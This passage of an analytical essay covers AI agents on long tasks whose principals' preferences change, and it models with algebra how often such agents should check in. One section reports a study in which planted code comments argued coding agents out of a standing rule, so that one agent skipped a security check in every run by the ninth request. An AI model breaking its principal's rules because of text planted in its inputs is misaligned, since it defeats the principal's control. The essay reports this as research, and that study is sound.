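# Long-Running AI Agents and Principals Whose Preferences Change

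## What it means for a task to outlast a preference

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and takes actions on someone's behalf with little supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The agent's brief is the set of instructions and goals it receives at the start, plus any later amendments. People have begun to give agents work that lasts for weeks or months, and in that time a principal may come to want something else. How the agent should respond depends on what has changed, and several different things can look like a change of mind.

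In one hypothetical case, a battery chemist asks an agent in January to spend six months finding the cheapest workable electrolyte for a grid-storage battery. The agent reads papers, ranks candidates by cost and sends samples to an outside laboratory, which needs three weeks for each batch. In April, when two batches chosen for their low cost are already on order, the chemist comes to care more about fire safety than about price.

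A 45-year-old gives an agent his savings to invest for growth over twenty years, and accepts in writing that their value may fall a long way during that time. In the second year, share prices drop 12% in a month, and he wants the money somewhere safe.

An increasingly frail 82-year-old widow asks an agent to arrange her care so that she can stay in her own house as long as possible. The agent books carers, follows up on referrals, fills in forms and, in line with her request, turns down a room in a nearby care home. After a winter spent mostly alone, she would rather live where there is company.

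In all of these cases, the agent learns of the change only after a delay. Until then, it follows an instruction that the principal would no longer give.

### One reward function for the whole task

Researchers usually represent what a principal wants as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action according to how well it satisfies the principal's preferences. In the standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process, the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. The reward function gives that step the number R(s, a, s′). The agent looks for the way of acting that makes the expected value of

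R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

as large as possible over the length of the task. The states and actions carry a time index, and R carries none. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe, existing methods for aligning AI systems with people model them in just this way, with a single static reward function (their own model lets it vary with the person's state of mind). Write Rₜ for the reward function that the principal holds at time t. The stationarity assumption is then that Rₜ = R₀ at every moment from the start of the task to its end.

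Someone who wants different things in different conditions may still have one fixed R. Since R takes the state as an input, it can give a high number to living at home while the widow can manage the stairs and a low one once she cannot. The assumption also doesn't require the agent to know R. The agent can be wrong about R from the first day even if R never changes.

For a single chat reply, the assumption has to hold only from when the user sends a message until she reads the answer, a few minutes at most. Each turn is a check-in, a chance for the system to learn from her new message what she wants now. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish a single session, in which a user often has a definite goal and a stable profile, from a period of months, over which both can shift.

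In *Neither Layer Alone*, Shen (2026) draws a similar distinction for software. Session-based systems assume the goal stays valid, while long-running agents have to track whether it does. Shen's example is an agent that resumes work with the instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval may still stand, or someone may have superseded it since the last session. If the stored record omits dates and later corrections, the agent sees the same text in both cases and must act the same way in both. Shen concludes that it therefore fails in at least one. That conclusion is a little too strong, because an agent that asks whether the approval still stands fails in neither case, though its question is unnecessary in one. But the agent can't tell from the text alone which case it is in.

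### The same assumption in training

Developers also assume stationarity earlier, when they train the model. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) find this assumption both when developers align a model to a fixed set of values or preferences and when a personalised assistant is aligned to its current estimate of the user's preferences. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most such pipelines fit one reward model to everybody's pooled choices. Those choices reflect what people preferred when they made them, although human preferences drift constantly, as the textbook *Reinforcement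 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) acknowledges.

Training relies on what many raters liked some time ago, while a task relies on what this chemist wanted in January, and either can go out of date without the other. A model trained on old data may still follow this morning's instruction well. Retraining on new data fixes outdated training, but even a newly retrained model will order the wrong electrolyte if nobody has updated its brief, which requires a check-in with the chemist. The two problems are hard to separate only when a developer trains a model on a single user. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot optimised against a reward model of one man's preferences at the outset. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

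### Elapsed time and working time

How long the assumption has to hold within a task depends on elapsed time, the calendar time from start to finish, including any waiting. Much of the published work on "long" tasks instead measures working time, either the time the agent spends acting or the human labour its work would replace. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, counts at least three senses of "long-running". One is planning over many dependent steps, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks with its time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with 50% reliability. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, warns in a footnote that he does not use "long horizon" to mean how long an agent can work without interruption.

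Prakash's example is an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works only briefly between waits. *Long running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which sells hosting for such systems, lists waits of hours to days for human approvals and minutes to months for scheduled wake-ups. Its example agent is dormant 99% of the time. At that ratio, the chemist's agent would work for about 44 hours in its six months.

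The risk of a changed preference depends on calendar time, because the saver can lose his nerve while the agent is dormant. A faster model does not help much, since the laboratory still takes three weeks over each batch. A job that would take a person a month but takes an agent an afternoon carries little more risk than a long chat. Rising scores on METR's measure therefore need not make the problem worse by themselves, but giving agents work that depends on other people's replies probably does.

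A model may also have a poor sense of how much time has passed. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. A model that gauges time by the amount of text would miss the difference in meaning, because the amount of text is similar in both cases. A brief can mislead a model in the same way, since an instruction from January may appear a page above yesterday's laboratory results and, without a date, won't look old.

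### Five things that look like a change of mind

Suppose the saver writes to his agent, "Get me out of shares." The agent cannot tell why from the message alone. The table lists five possible reasons, each belonging to a different part of the model above.

| What lies behind the message | Where the difference is | The saver's reason | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed goal | In R itself | Faced with the same prospects, he now values safety above growth | Amend the brief and stop work that served only the old goal |
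| The same goal in changed circumstances | In the state s | He has lost his job, and would always have wanted cash in that event | Keep the goal, change the plan, and watch for such events |
| New knowledge about the means | In beliefs about what each action leads to | He has learned that fees eat most of his fund's growth | Check the claim and, if it is right, find a better route to growth |
| A badly stated brief | In the agent's version of R, wrong from the first day | He always meant to buy a house in five years and never mentioned it | Correct the brief and review everything done under it |
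| Fluctuation | In his answer, while R stays the same | Yesterday's fall frightened him, and by next week he will be calm | Confirm before doing anything hard to reverse |

Only the changed goal breaks the stationarity assumption. It is a preference change in the strict sense, a lasting difference in what the principal wants given the same facts. But an agent that ignores the message will also go wrong in the next three cases, and sometimes in the last.

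In the chemist's case, what the agent should do depends on why her instructions changed. Regulators may have tightened the fire rules in March, in which case she may still want what she always wanted, a battery she can sell, and an agent that followed the news could have proposed the change itself. Or she may have learned that the cheap electrolytes need costly fireproofing, which makes the safer ones cheaper overall. Or she may have assumed in January that nobody would consider a flammable liquid. Then the brief was wrong from the start, and the agent has to go back over the whole ranking, including candidates it rejected in the first week. If instead she has simply come to care more about fires than cost, the work up to April was right when the agent did it. The cost figures are still good, but the two batches on order need attention.

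The widow's case is hard to place in a single category. She is frailer, which is a change of circumstances, and she now knows what a winter alone is like, which is new knowledge. Her preferences may also have changed, so that she values company more than living in her own home. One could argue that she always wanted company and safety, and that the house was only a means to them. Much of decision theory favors this kind of explanation. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, notes that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do, and argues that an unforeseen possibility can change them too.

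An agent does not have to settle that dispute, because its brief, a short text about staying at home, is out of date whichever side is right. A workable test for a change of goal is whether the agent could have derived the new wish from the brief and the news alone. If a carer falls ill, the agent can work out that the widow needs another. But it could not have derived her wish to move into a care home from an instruction to keep her out of one, so it should treat that wish as a change of goal and ask her about it.

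Fluctuation is hard to handle because acting on it and ignoring it are both risky. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions within two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard, so one contrary answer is weak evidence that anything has changed. Still, some of this instability may not be noise. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. That could be fatigue, which an agent should disregard, or it could be people working out what they think, which it should follow. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle which it is, and that researchers also need people's reasons. Carroll and colleagues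 also warn that methods that learn a reward function from behaviour pick up beliefs, moods and biases along with preferences. The learned function can therefore change when the preference has not.

So the agent should ask the saver whether he wants to sell and why. Asking why does not mean refusing to sell, and the money is his. Whether his written acceptance of losses can ever bind him against a later instruction is a separate question.

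Benchmarks for agents tend to isolate one or two of these possibilities. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) changes the simulated world without announcement over several weeks but keeps the initial constraints fixed, so it tests only changed circumstances. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) leaves needed information out of the user's opening request and, separately, changes five of each simulated user's 28 preferences over four months. A high score on one kind of test may not predict a high score on the other. An agent that upholds its first constraints to the end would serve the widow well when a carer falls ill, but badly after that winter. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found in June that preference benchmarks treated closer adherence as strictly better, and that none gave an agent credit for declining to apply a preference that no longer had authority.

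### When the agent changes instead

An agent can also depart from a brief that still matches exactly what the principal wants. Researchers call this goal drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule, followed by a series of twelve programming requests, and planted code comments containing arguments against the rule. In one experiment the rule favoured speed over a security check. The agent built on GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run, although the instruction had not changed. The other two models in the experiment rarely broke this rule. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the codebases were small and the rules somewhat contrived.

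Goal drift and stale instructions call for opposite treatment. A developer can reduce drift by making the agent follow its brief more strictly, but this also makes the agent slower to adapt when the principal's preferences change. An evaluation that measures only fidelity to the January brief would approve of an agent that orders a third batch of cheap electrolyte and would mistake it for drift if the agent switched to prioritizing safety when the chemist asked.

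The two cases differ in where the reason for the departure comes from. The chemist's own word is grounds for amending the brief. The planted comments were written as if by colleagues and auditors, and some announced new legal requirements. In a real project, such a notice might be true and might well change what the principal wants, so the agent should take it to her and let her decide.

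## How the cost of assuming fixed preferences grows with time

An agent that treats its brief as fixed loses nothing until the principal's goal changes. The loss then grows a little each day until the agent learns of the change. The total depends on how often goals change and how long the agent takes to find out, and it can be estimated roughly with simple algebra. All the parameter values here are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Measured rates of change have to come from surveys, patients and long projects run by people.

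### Sudden changes

Let λ be the rate at which the principal's goal changes, per month, and suppose a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance of at least one change within a time T is then

1 − exp(−λT).

If a principal's preferences change at a rate of λ = 0.05 per month, or once every twenty months on average, the chance of at least one change is about 1 in 15,000 during a one-hour chat and 26% during a six-month task.

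The next quantity is how much work goes wrong. If everything the agent does after the change is worthless to the principal, the expected amount of misdirected work in a task with no check-in is

T − (1 − exp(−λT)) / λ,

which is close to λT²/2 when λT is small. The square appears because a longer task gives the goal more time to change and also leaves more work to spoil once it has. With monthly check-ins, a six-month task behaves like six separate one-month tasks, each with its own small loss.

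| Length of task | Check-ins | Expected misdirected work | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 0.82 months | 14% |
| 6 months | Monthly | 0.15 months | 2.5% |
| 2 years | None | 10 months | 42% |
| 2 years | Monthly | 0.59 months | 2.5% |

The two-year task with monthly check-ins wastes less work than the six-month task with none. If Δ is the check-in interval, the share of work lost is roughly λΔ/2, so the length of the task affects this share only if nobody checks in. The same factor of one half applies when engineers inspect machines for hidden faults. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* shows that a failure goes unnoticed on average for half the time between inspections.

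These figures probably overstate the waste. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) simulates users whose intentions shift, and assumes that the core of a request usually survives. For example, someone who wanted a chair still wants one, but with new features. This assumption is a design choice, not a measurement, but it is plausible for the chemist, whose cost figures remain useful after she starts to care more about fire. If 70% of the later work kept its value, the 0.82 months would shrink to 0.25. But some misdirected work creates more work because somebody has to undo it.

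### Gradual changes

Not every preference changes in a jump. The share of his savings that the saver would like to hold in shares might creep from 80% to 76% to 77% without his ever deciding anything. The simplest model of this is a random walk, in which the preferred share x moves each month by a random amount with variance q, and no move depends on the one before. Suppose also that the loss is the square of the error, so that being ten points off costs four times as much as being five points off. An agent that goes on using the answer it got t months ago then has an expected loss of

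E[(xₜ − x₀)²] = qt.

The loss at any moment grows in proportion to the time since the last check-in. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (2017) gives the same result for a receiver tracking a distant signal. With q set to one, the expected squared error of the last known value equals that value's age. Averaged over a check-in interval of length Δ, the loss is qΔ/2, which has the same form as the average loss of λΔ/2 for sudden changes.

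A random walk has no limit, though, and many preferences may have one. The saver could grow nervous after a crash and recover his usual attitude over the following year. The standard model for this, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, is a random walk with a pull back towards a long-run mean, and θ measures the strength of the pull. Ornee and Sun (2019), in *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues*, give the expected squared error for an estimator that knows the mean and allows for the pull. With q for the variance, it is

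(q / 2θ) × (1 − exp(−2θt)).

An agent that just holds on to the last answer does worse. Averaged over the answers the principal might have given, its loss is

(q / θ) × (1 − exp(−θt)).

Both expected losses are close to qt at first, then level off at q/(2θ) and q/θ respectively. With q = 4 and θ = 0.1, the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the expected loss) grows as follows:

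| Time since last check-in | Random walk | Return to a mean, old answer kept | Return to a mean, pull allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 years | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 20 years | 31 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Assuming fixed preferences therefore does not always lead to a large error over a long task. If the saver's attitude always returns to roughly the same place, an agent that never asked him again would be about six points off after twenty years, which he might not notice. If his attitude drifts freely, the agent would be 31 points off. The models hardly differ in the first six months, so an agent cannot tell early on which one describes its principal. It would need years of his answers, or evidence from other people, to find out.

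### How often to check in

Check-ins cost something too, if only the principal's time and patience. Let c be the cost of one check-in and w the value of a month's work. With a check-in every Δ months, the cost per month is

c/Δ + wλΔ/2.

The first term is the cost of asking and the second is the expected loss from stale instructions. Shortening the interval raises the first and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives −c/Δ² + wλ/2 = 0, and so the best interval is

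Δ* = √(2c / (wλ)).

Suppose a month of the agent's work is worth $1,000, a check-in costs $25 of the principal's time, and λ is 0.05. Then the best interval between check-ins is Δ* = √(50/50), or one month. The check-ins cost $25 a month, and the remaining misdirected work costs another $25. If the work is worth a hundred times as much, or $100,000 a month, the best interval falls to a tenth of a month, about three days, and the combined cost is $500 a month. An agent that still asked once a month would cost its principal about $2,525 a month.

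The formula also implies that checking in is not worthwhile on short tasks. One check-in halfway through a task of length T saves wλT²/4, which exceeds the cost of asking only if T is longer than about 1.4 times Δ*. In the $1,000 case, the agent can finish any task shorter than six weeks without checking in. If its work were worth only $20 a month, the threshold would be ten months, so it could treat the principal's preferences as fixed throughout a six-month job.

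Engineers worked out this trade-off long ago. Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe it for machines whose failures nobody sees until an inspection, and name the policy of Barlow and co-workers as the best known solution. Operators of large computers face a similar choice about how often to save their work. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) rederives a formula that Young published in 1974, √(2·T_f·T_s), where T_f is the average time between failures and T_s is the time a save takes. Substituting 1/λ for T_f and c/w for T_s gives the check-in formula. A machine that fails once an hour and needs one second to save should save about every 1.4 minutes. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while a change of mind spoils the work done until the next check-in, but the average loss in both cases is half an interval.

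For AI agents, the best evidence on this trade-off concerns the agent's own mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled tasks in which any step can go wrong and an error makes every later step wrong too. They compared the model's schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end, using simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the intermediate checks, the 48 participants finished 13.54% sooner on average, and 39 of them preferred working that way. The long tasks Zhou and colleagues had in mind last 10 to 30 minutes. At λ = 0.05, a goal would change during about one in 29,000 half-hour tasks, so it was reasonable to leave goal changes out of the model.

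Nobody will know λ exactly, but the square root in the formula limits the effect of errors. If the true rate is four times the assumed one, the agent asks half as often as it should, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. The rate can also change over time. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* lets the density of checks vary over time and gives a worst-case schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown. With a varying schedule, the widow's agent would call more often after a fall or a bereavement than in a quiet summer.

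λ should include only the changes that the agent would otherwise miss. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models a program that manages investments for a client whose risk aversion shifts with age, the market and life events. The program can track age and the market by itself, so it has to ask the client only about changes caused by life events. The best frequency of contact rises with the rate of those changes, but biased answers lower it.

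A principal who speaks up unprompted reduces λ further. Ornee and Sun find that a sampler that can see the signal should send an update when the receiver's error passes a threshold, and that this beats any schedule set without observing the signal. Here, the principal can see the signal. If the chemist wrote to her agent on the day she began to worry about fire, the agent would hardly need to ask. Scheduled check-ins are for principals who don't notice that their preferences have changed, or who have forgotten what the agent is still doing for them.

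Participants in the user study *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) wanted a high degree of control over long projects without the "social overhead of constant management". The paper proposes that the AI agree with the person in advance on which milestones and ambiguities call for a check-in, and do some preparatory work so that the person can decide quickly. Both would lower c, the cost of a check-in. But even if a check-in cost $0.25 instead of $25, constant contact wouldn't be justified, since the best interval in the $1,000 case would still be three days. *Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market With Information Costs and Transactions Costs* (Abel, Eberly and Panageas, 2009) reaches a similar result for a consumer who pays a little each time she looks at her investments. Unless moving money is expensive, she settles into looking at regular intervals, which can be long even when a look costs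 almost nothing.

Each question has a higher cost when one person has many agents, because the questions queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only now and then and answers at most one question at a time. The best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal. Across 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounts for how tasks delay one another had an average cost 18–31% lower than those of three standard rules. Ten agents that each apply the square-root formula with c = 25 would therefore probably ask too often. Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. In their model, however, the agents are missing a fact that doesn't change. When the question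 is whether the goal itself still stands, an agent can safely continue less of its remaining work.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The formula spreads the value of the work evenly over the month. In practice an agent may spend weeks on reading and comparing that it could easily redo, and then one afternoon on signing a contract. For a single irreversible step, the relevant comparison is between the cost of asking and the chance that the principal has changed her mind since the last check-in, times the damage if she has. If s is the time since that check-in and L the damage, the agent should ask first whenever

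λsL > c.

Suppose the saver is now 65 and his agent is about to buy him a life annuity, which pays an income until death in return for a lump sum. *Optimal Annuitization Time under a Mortality Shock* (2026) notes that this purchase is usually irreversible, so the capital can't be recovered if needs change. If an unwanted annuity would cost him $50,000, then with λ = 0.05 and c = 25 the agent should ask unless it has heard from him in about the last seven hours.

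Asking reveals what he wants today, but he may want something else next year, when the annuity will still be there. Economists met this problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about future benefits gives a reason to hold back from development that nobody can reverse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. An owner can develop a tract of land now or leave it, and by the second period will have learned how valuable each use is. If D and P are the second-period benefits of developed and preserved land, the option value of leaving it for now is

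E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

The first term is what the owner can expect if she chooses after learning, and the second is what she can expect if she commits beforehand to whichever option looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because if she waits she can still make the choice she would have made earlier. The difference does not depend on her disliking risk.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that next year the saver will still want a secure income above all, and a 30% chance that he will care more about leaving money to his children. An annuity typically leaves nothing to heirs. The entries show what each option is worth to him.

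| | Still wants income (70%) | Wants to leave money (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the annuity now | 100 | 40 | 82 |
| Commit to keeping the savings | 75 | 90 | 79.5 |
| Wait a year, ask, then choose | 100 | 90 | 97 |

The option value is 97 − 82 = 15, so the agent should wait unless a year's delay costs the principal more than 15 in lost income. An agent that treats the principal's present wishes as permanent looks only at the first column, compares 100 with 75, and buys immediately.

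In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Someone with fixed and known tastes values a set exactly as highly as its best member, so an extra option she would not pick adds nothing. But some people strictly prefer the union of two sets to either set alone. Kreps proved that people who never prefer a smaller set to a larger one containing it behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Besides making an agent slow to notice a change, the stationarity assumption therefore sets the value of keeping options open to zero, so the agent will give up any number of them for a small gain today.

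Waiting has value only if the agent learns something while it waits. The OECD says the chance to gather new information is necessary, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, and Fisher makes the same point. An agent that puts off the annuity for a year and then buys it without asking the principal has lost a year's income for no benefit.

Instead of waiting, the saver's agent could make the step reversible. In the model of *Optimal Reversible Annuities to Minimize the Probability of Lifetime Ruin* (2010), a retiree who can never cash in an annuity buys one only when she is rich enough for it to cover all her spending. If she can surrender it for a small charge, she buys some earlier. She is uncertain about how long she will live and what her investments will earn, but the agent could apply the same reasoning to uncertainty about the saver's tastes. A cancellation clause might be worth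 paying for if it cost less than the option value and let him have his income now.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. When the widow's agent turned down the room in the care home, it kept her in her house as she had asked, but somebody else may now have the room. A general instruction to prefer inaction would not account for this risk. The agent has to consider which options, including waiting, would rule out something she might later want.

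### Whether faster agents remove the problem

There is a good argument that this worry is temporary. Mitchell and colleagues attribute shifts in users' goals over months to ageing and to changes in personality and surroundings. Faster computers don't speed up any of these, so an agent that finishes sooner leaves less time for its user's goals to shift.

For work done entirely on a computer, a faster agent can reduce the expected loss from a change in preferences. If an agent does the six-month project worth $1,000 a month a hundred times faster, it finishes in under two days, and the chance of a change in that time falls from 26% to 0.3%. The work is now worth $100,000 a month, so a stale instruction does damage a hundred times faster, but the expected loss over the whole project is only $9, less than the $25 cost of one check-in. Any speed-up beyond about eighteenfold would make a check-in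 during this project not worth its cost. A literature review, a proof or a piece of software could be sped up this way, provided that no step waits for other people.

A faster agent would barely reduce the risk in the chemist's project. Suppose the laboratory tests eight batches one after another, at three weeks each, and the agent's reading and planning take the other two weeks of the half-year. A hundredfold speed-up removes nearly all of those two weeks but leaves the 24 weeks of laboratory work, so the chance of a changed goal drops only from 26% to 24%. The agent could reduce the risk to about 3% by ordering all eight batches at once, but it would then commit the whole budget before seeing any results and lose the option value of choosing later batches based on earlier ones.

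A faster agent cannot shorten tasks such as saving for the future or caring for someone. The saver wants his money in twenty years, and his savings need that time to grow. At λ = 0.05, his goal would change twelve times before then. The widow needs care for as long as she lives. A faster agent may fill in her forms sooner, but it will be exposed to changes in her wishes for just as long as a slower one.

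The argument that the cost grows with time assumes that preferences change as months pass, but the agent's results can also change them. A chemist who reads six months of findings in one weekend may revise her aims as much as if she had read them over six months, and an agent that has already started the next stage will still be working from her old aims. In such cases, the agent should check in after delivering important results, however little time has passed.

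People may also respond to faster agents by giving them more to do. If an agent that works a hundred times faster spends six months on one open-ended brief, the expected loss with no check-in is about $82,000 instead of $820, and the agent should check in every three days. A principal who gives it a hundred two-day projects in turn avoids most of that loss, because she tells the agent what she currently wants with each new project.

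## Learning a changing preference from occasional, biased answers

The formula for the best check-in interval assumed that the principal's answers are accurate. If recent events distort her answers, an agent that asks more often can end up with a worse idea of what she wants, even when asking is no burden to her. Economists have modelled this problem for robo-advisers, which are automated investment managers like the saver's agent.

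### What a stale estimate costs

A robo-adviser sums up a client's attitude to risk in one number, her risk aversion γ. In the standard model, she values a portfolio at its expected return minus γ/2 times the variance of that return. If she divides her money between shares and a safe account for a single period, the best proportion to hold in shares is

x = excess return / (γ × variance),

where the excess return is what shares earn on average above the safe account. Suppose this is 6% a year and the volatility of shares (the standard deviation of their yearly return) is 18%, so that the variance is 0.0324. A client with a risk aversion of 3 should then hold about 62% of her savings in shares, and a client with a risk aversion of 5 about 37%.

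Suppose the saver's risk aversion rises from 3 to 5 without his agent learning of it. By his new preferences, holding 62% in shares is worth 0.62% a year more to him than the safe account, while holding 37% would be worth 1.11% more. The outdated estimate therefore costs him about 0.5% of his savings a year, or $490 on $100,000. This cost comes from bearing risk he no longer wants, not from lower returns, since the larger holding earns more on average. In a month when share prices drop 12%, he loses $7,400 instead of $4,400.

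If the agent estimates the client's risk aversion as g when it is actually γ, she loses a fraction (γ/g − 1)² of the benefit she could get from holding shares. Small errors do little harm, since an estimate 10% off loses her about 1% of that benefit. But if her true risk aversion is twice the estimate, she would do just as well with everything in the safe account.

### How the answers go wrong

The model of Capponi and colleagues moves in monthly steps. A client's actual risk aversion is the product of three factors: one rises with age, one depends on whether the economy is growing or in recession, and one reflects her personal circumstances. The third factor stays the same in most months, but with probability p a shock, such as a change in income, multiplies it by a random amount. In the paper's illustrations p is 0.05, the same as λ in the earlier examples, and the shocks are large, with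 a typical upward one only a little smaller than a jump from 3 to 5.

At each meeting the client reports a number, which is her actual risk aversion multiplied by

exp(−β × m).

Here m is the average monthly amount by which the market has beaten its expected return since the last meeting, and β is her sensitivity to it. She reports too low a number after a good run and too high a number after a bad one.

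Suppose the saver's true risk aversion is still 3, his β is 4, as in one of the paper's illustrations, and shares fall 12% in a month when he expected them to rise 0.5%. An agent that asks him every month gets an answer of 4.9 and cuts his allocation to shares from 62% to 37%, just as it would after a lasting change. If the other months are ordinary, an agent that asks every three months gets 3.5 and holds 52% in shares, and one that asks once a year gets 3.1 and holds 59%.

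Between meetings, the adviser relies on the client's last report for the personal factor, the only factor it cannot track by itself. It uses the resulting estimate to choose a portfolio. Because the client will keep investing for many months, the full rule adds a correction to the one-period formula. If her risk aversion falls after gains and rises after losses, a good month also leads to larger holdings later, which widens the range of her possible final wealth. The adviser therefore holds fewer shares from the start. An agent that expects a preference to change may thus have reason to act differently before the change happens.

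### The best interval when asking is free

Capponi and colleagues measure how well the portfolio fits the client by the average size of γ/g − 1 over the whole investment period, which is roughly the percentage error in her holding of shares. Zero is a perfect fit. For a check-in interval of Δ months, they approximate it by

√(2/π) × [ (βσ/√Δ) × (1 − s) + √(β²σ²/Δ + σₑ²) × s ], with s = p(Δ − 1)/2.

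In this formula, σ is the monthly volatility of the market, σₑ is the size of the personal shocks, and s is roughly the chance that a shock has happened since the last meeting. The first term is the error from a biased answer alone, and the second is the error when the adviser has also missed a shock. The table applies the formula with the paper's values of 20% a year for volatility and 0.64 for σₑ.

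| Client | Asked monthly | Every 2 months | Every 4 months | Yearly | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4, p = 0.05 | 18% | 14% | 12% | 18% | 4 months |
| Half the bias (β = 2) | 9% | 8% | 8% | 16% | 2–3 months |
| Twice as many shocks (p = 0.10) | 18% | 15% | 16% | 31% | 3 months |
| No bias (β = 0) | 0% | 1% | 4% | 14% | 1 month |

An adviser that asks the first client every month is no more accurate than one that asks her once a year. Capponi and colleagues prove that any client who has both biases and personal shocks has exactly one best interval. Greater bias or a more volatile market lengthens it, while larger or more frequent shocks shorten it. If the small cross terms are left out, the best interval is about

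Δ* ≈ (βσ / pσₑ)^(2/3),

so doubling the bias lengthens it by about 60%.

In the one-period example, the client's loss depends on the square of the error, so rare large errors count for more. By this measure, the first client's best interval is about two months, at which she loses about 4% of the benefit of holding shares. She loses 6% if the adviser asks monthly and 16% if it asks yearly. On savings of $100,000, asking monthly instead of every two months costs her only a few tens of dollars a year. Capponi and colleagues also try a measure based on the full multi-month portfolio, which gives somewhat longer best intervals than their main measure.

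The result also depends on how the bias works. Waiting helps in the model only because the client reacts to the average return since the last meeting, in which good and bad months cancel out. If she reacted only to last month's news, waiting would not reduce the bias, and the adviser should ask every month. Asking every month would also be best if the adviser knew β, because it sees the same returns as the client and could divide the distortion out of her answer. The adviser in the model uses her answer uncorrected, which makes sense if, as the paper suggests, the bias represents a client who overrides its proposals.

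What counts as bias is also debatable. The model treats a rise in risk aversion during a recession as part of the client's actual preferences, but a rise after a bad month as a mistake, because past returns don't predict future ones. That is a stronger reason to distrust her forecasts than to distrust her dislike of losses, since she may have found out only this month what losing 12% feels like.

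Following a client's preference can lower their returns even when the preference is genuine. In ten-year simulations, clients who held 60% in shares throughout earned 88% on average, while those who cut that holding by three-tenths in every recession earned 74%, though their outcomes varied less. Capponi and colleagues suggest encouraging clients to keep their proportions fixed, although under their model the clients who cut back are getting what they want.

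### Limits on changing one's mind

To support their result, Capponi and colleagues cite a rule at Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser that gives each client a risk score. Wealthfront's *The Right and Wrong Reasons to Change Your Risk Tolerance* (2014) says that the software allows one change of score a month, and that the company encourages anyone who attempts more than three changes in a year to try another manager. The rule may have lapsed. The post is still online, but Wealthfront's newer explanation of its risk scores (2026) discourages frequent changes without mentioning a limit, and the instructions in its *How do I change my risk level for my Automated Investing Account* don't mention one either. Revolut, a rival, lets clients of its robo-adviser change their model portfolio only once a month.

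The 2014 post also compares changes in clients' scores with market performance. Only a small number of clients reacted to market swings, but clients raised their scores more often when the market did well and lowered them more often when it did badly. This is evidence that the bias exists, but not that asking less often reduces it.

Wealthfront adds that clients ask about changing their score most often when markets are well up or well down. This qualifies the earlier point that a principal who speaks up unprompted saves the agent a check-in. The chemist's message about fire safety is probably good evidence of what she wants, but the saver is most likely to write when his answer is least reliable. Capponi and colleagues expect meetings triggered by the market to be more biased than scheduled ones.

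A cap on changes treats a fright and a lasting change alike. If the saver moved his score on Monday and lost his job on Friday, a monthly cap would delay a change he needs. Wealthfront's advice is more useful here, because it counts a large shift in income, wealth or living costs as a good reason to change the score and market performance as a bad one. An agent could ask often about events of the first kind, which the saver can report accurately on any day, and only rarely about how much risk he feels like taking. Wealthfront already does something similar. According to its *Client Agreements* (2025), it emails clients every quarter to ask whether their finances or objectives have changed. It does this to comply with an American investment rule, though, so the interval is weak evidence of how often an agent should ask.

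### Regret when the target moves

The robo-advising result depends on a particular model of how a client changes. Learning theory has guarantees that hold for almost any pattern of change, as long as the total change is limited. These guarantees concern regret, the total reward an agent would have earned by making the best choice at every moment minus what it actually earned. The average loss per decision shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than time. If regret grows in proportion to time, the agent keeps losing at the same rate however much experience it gains.

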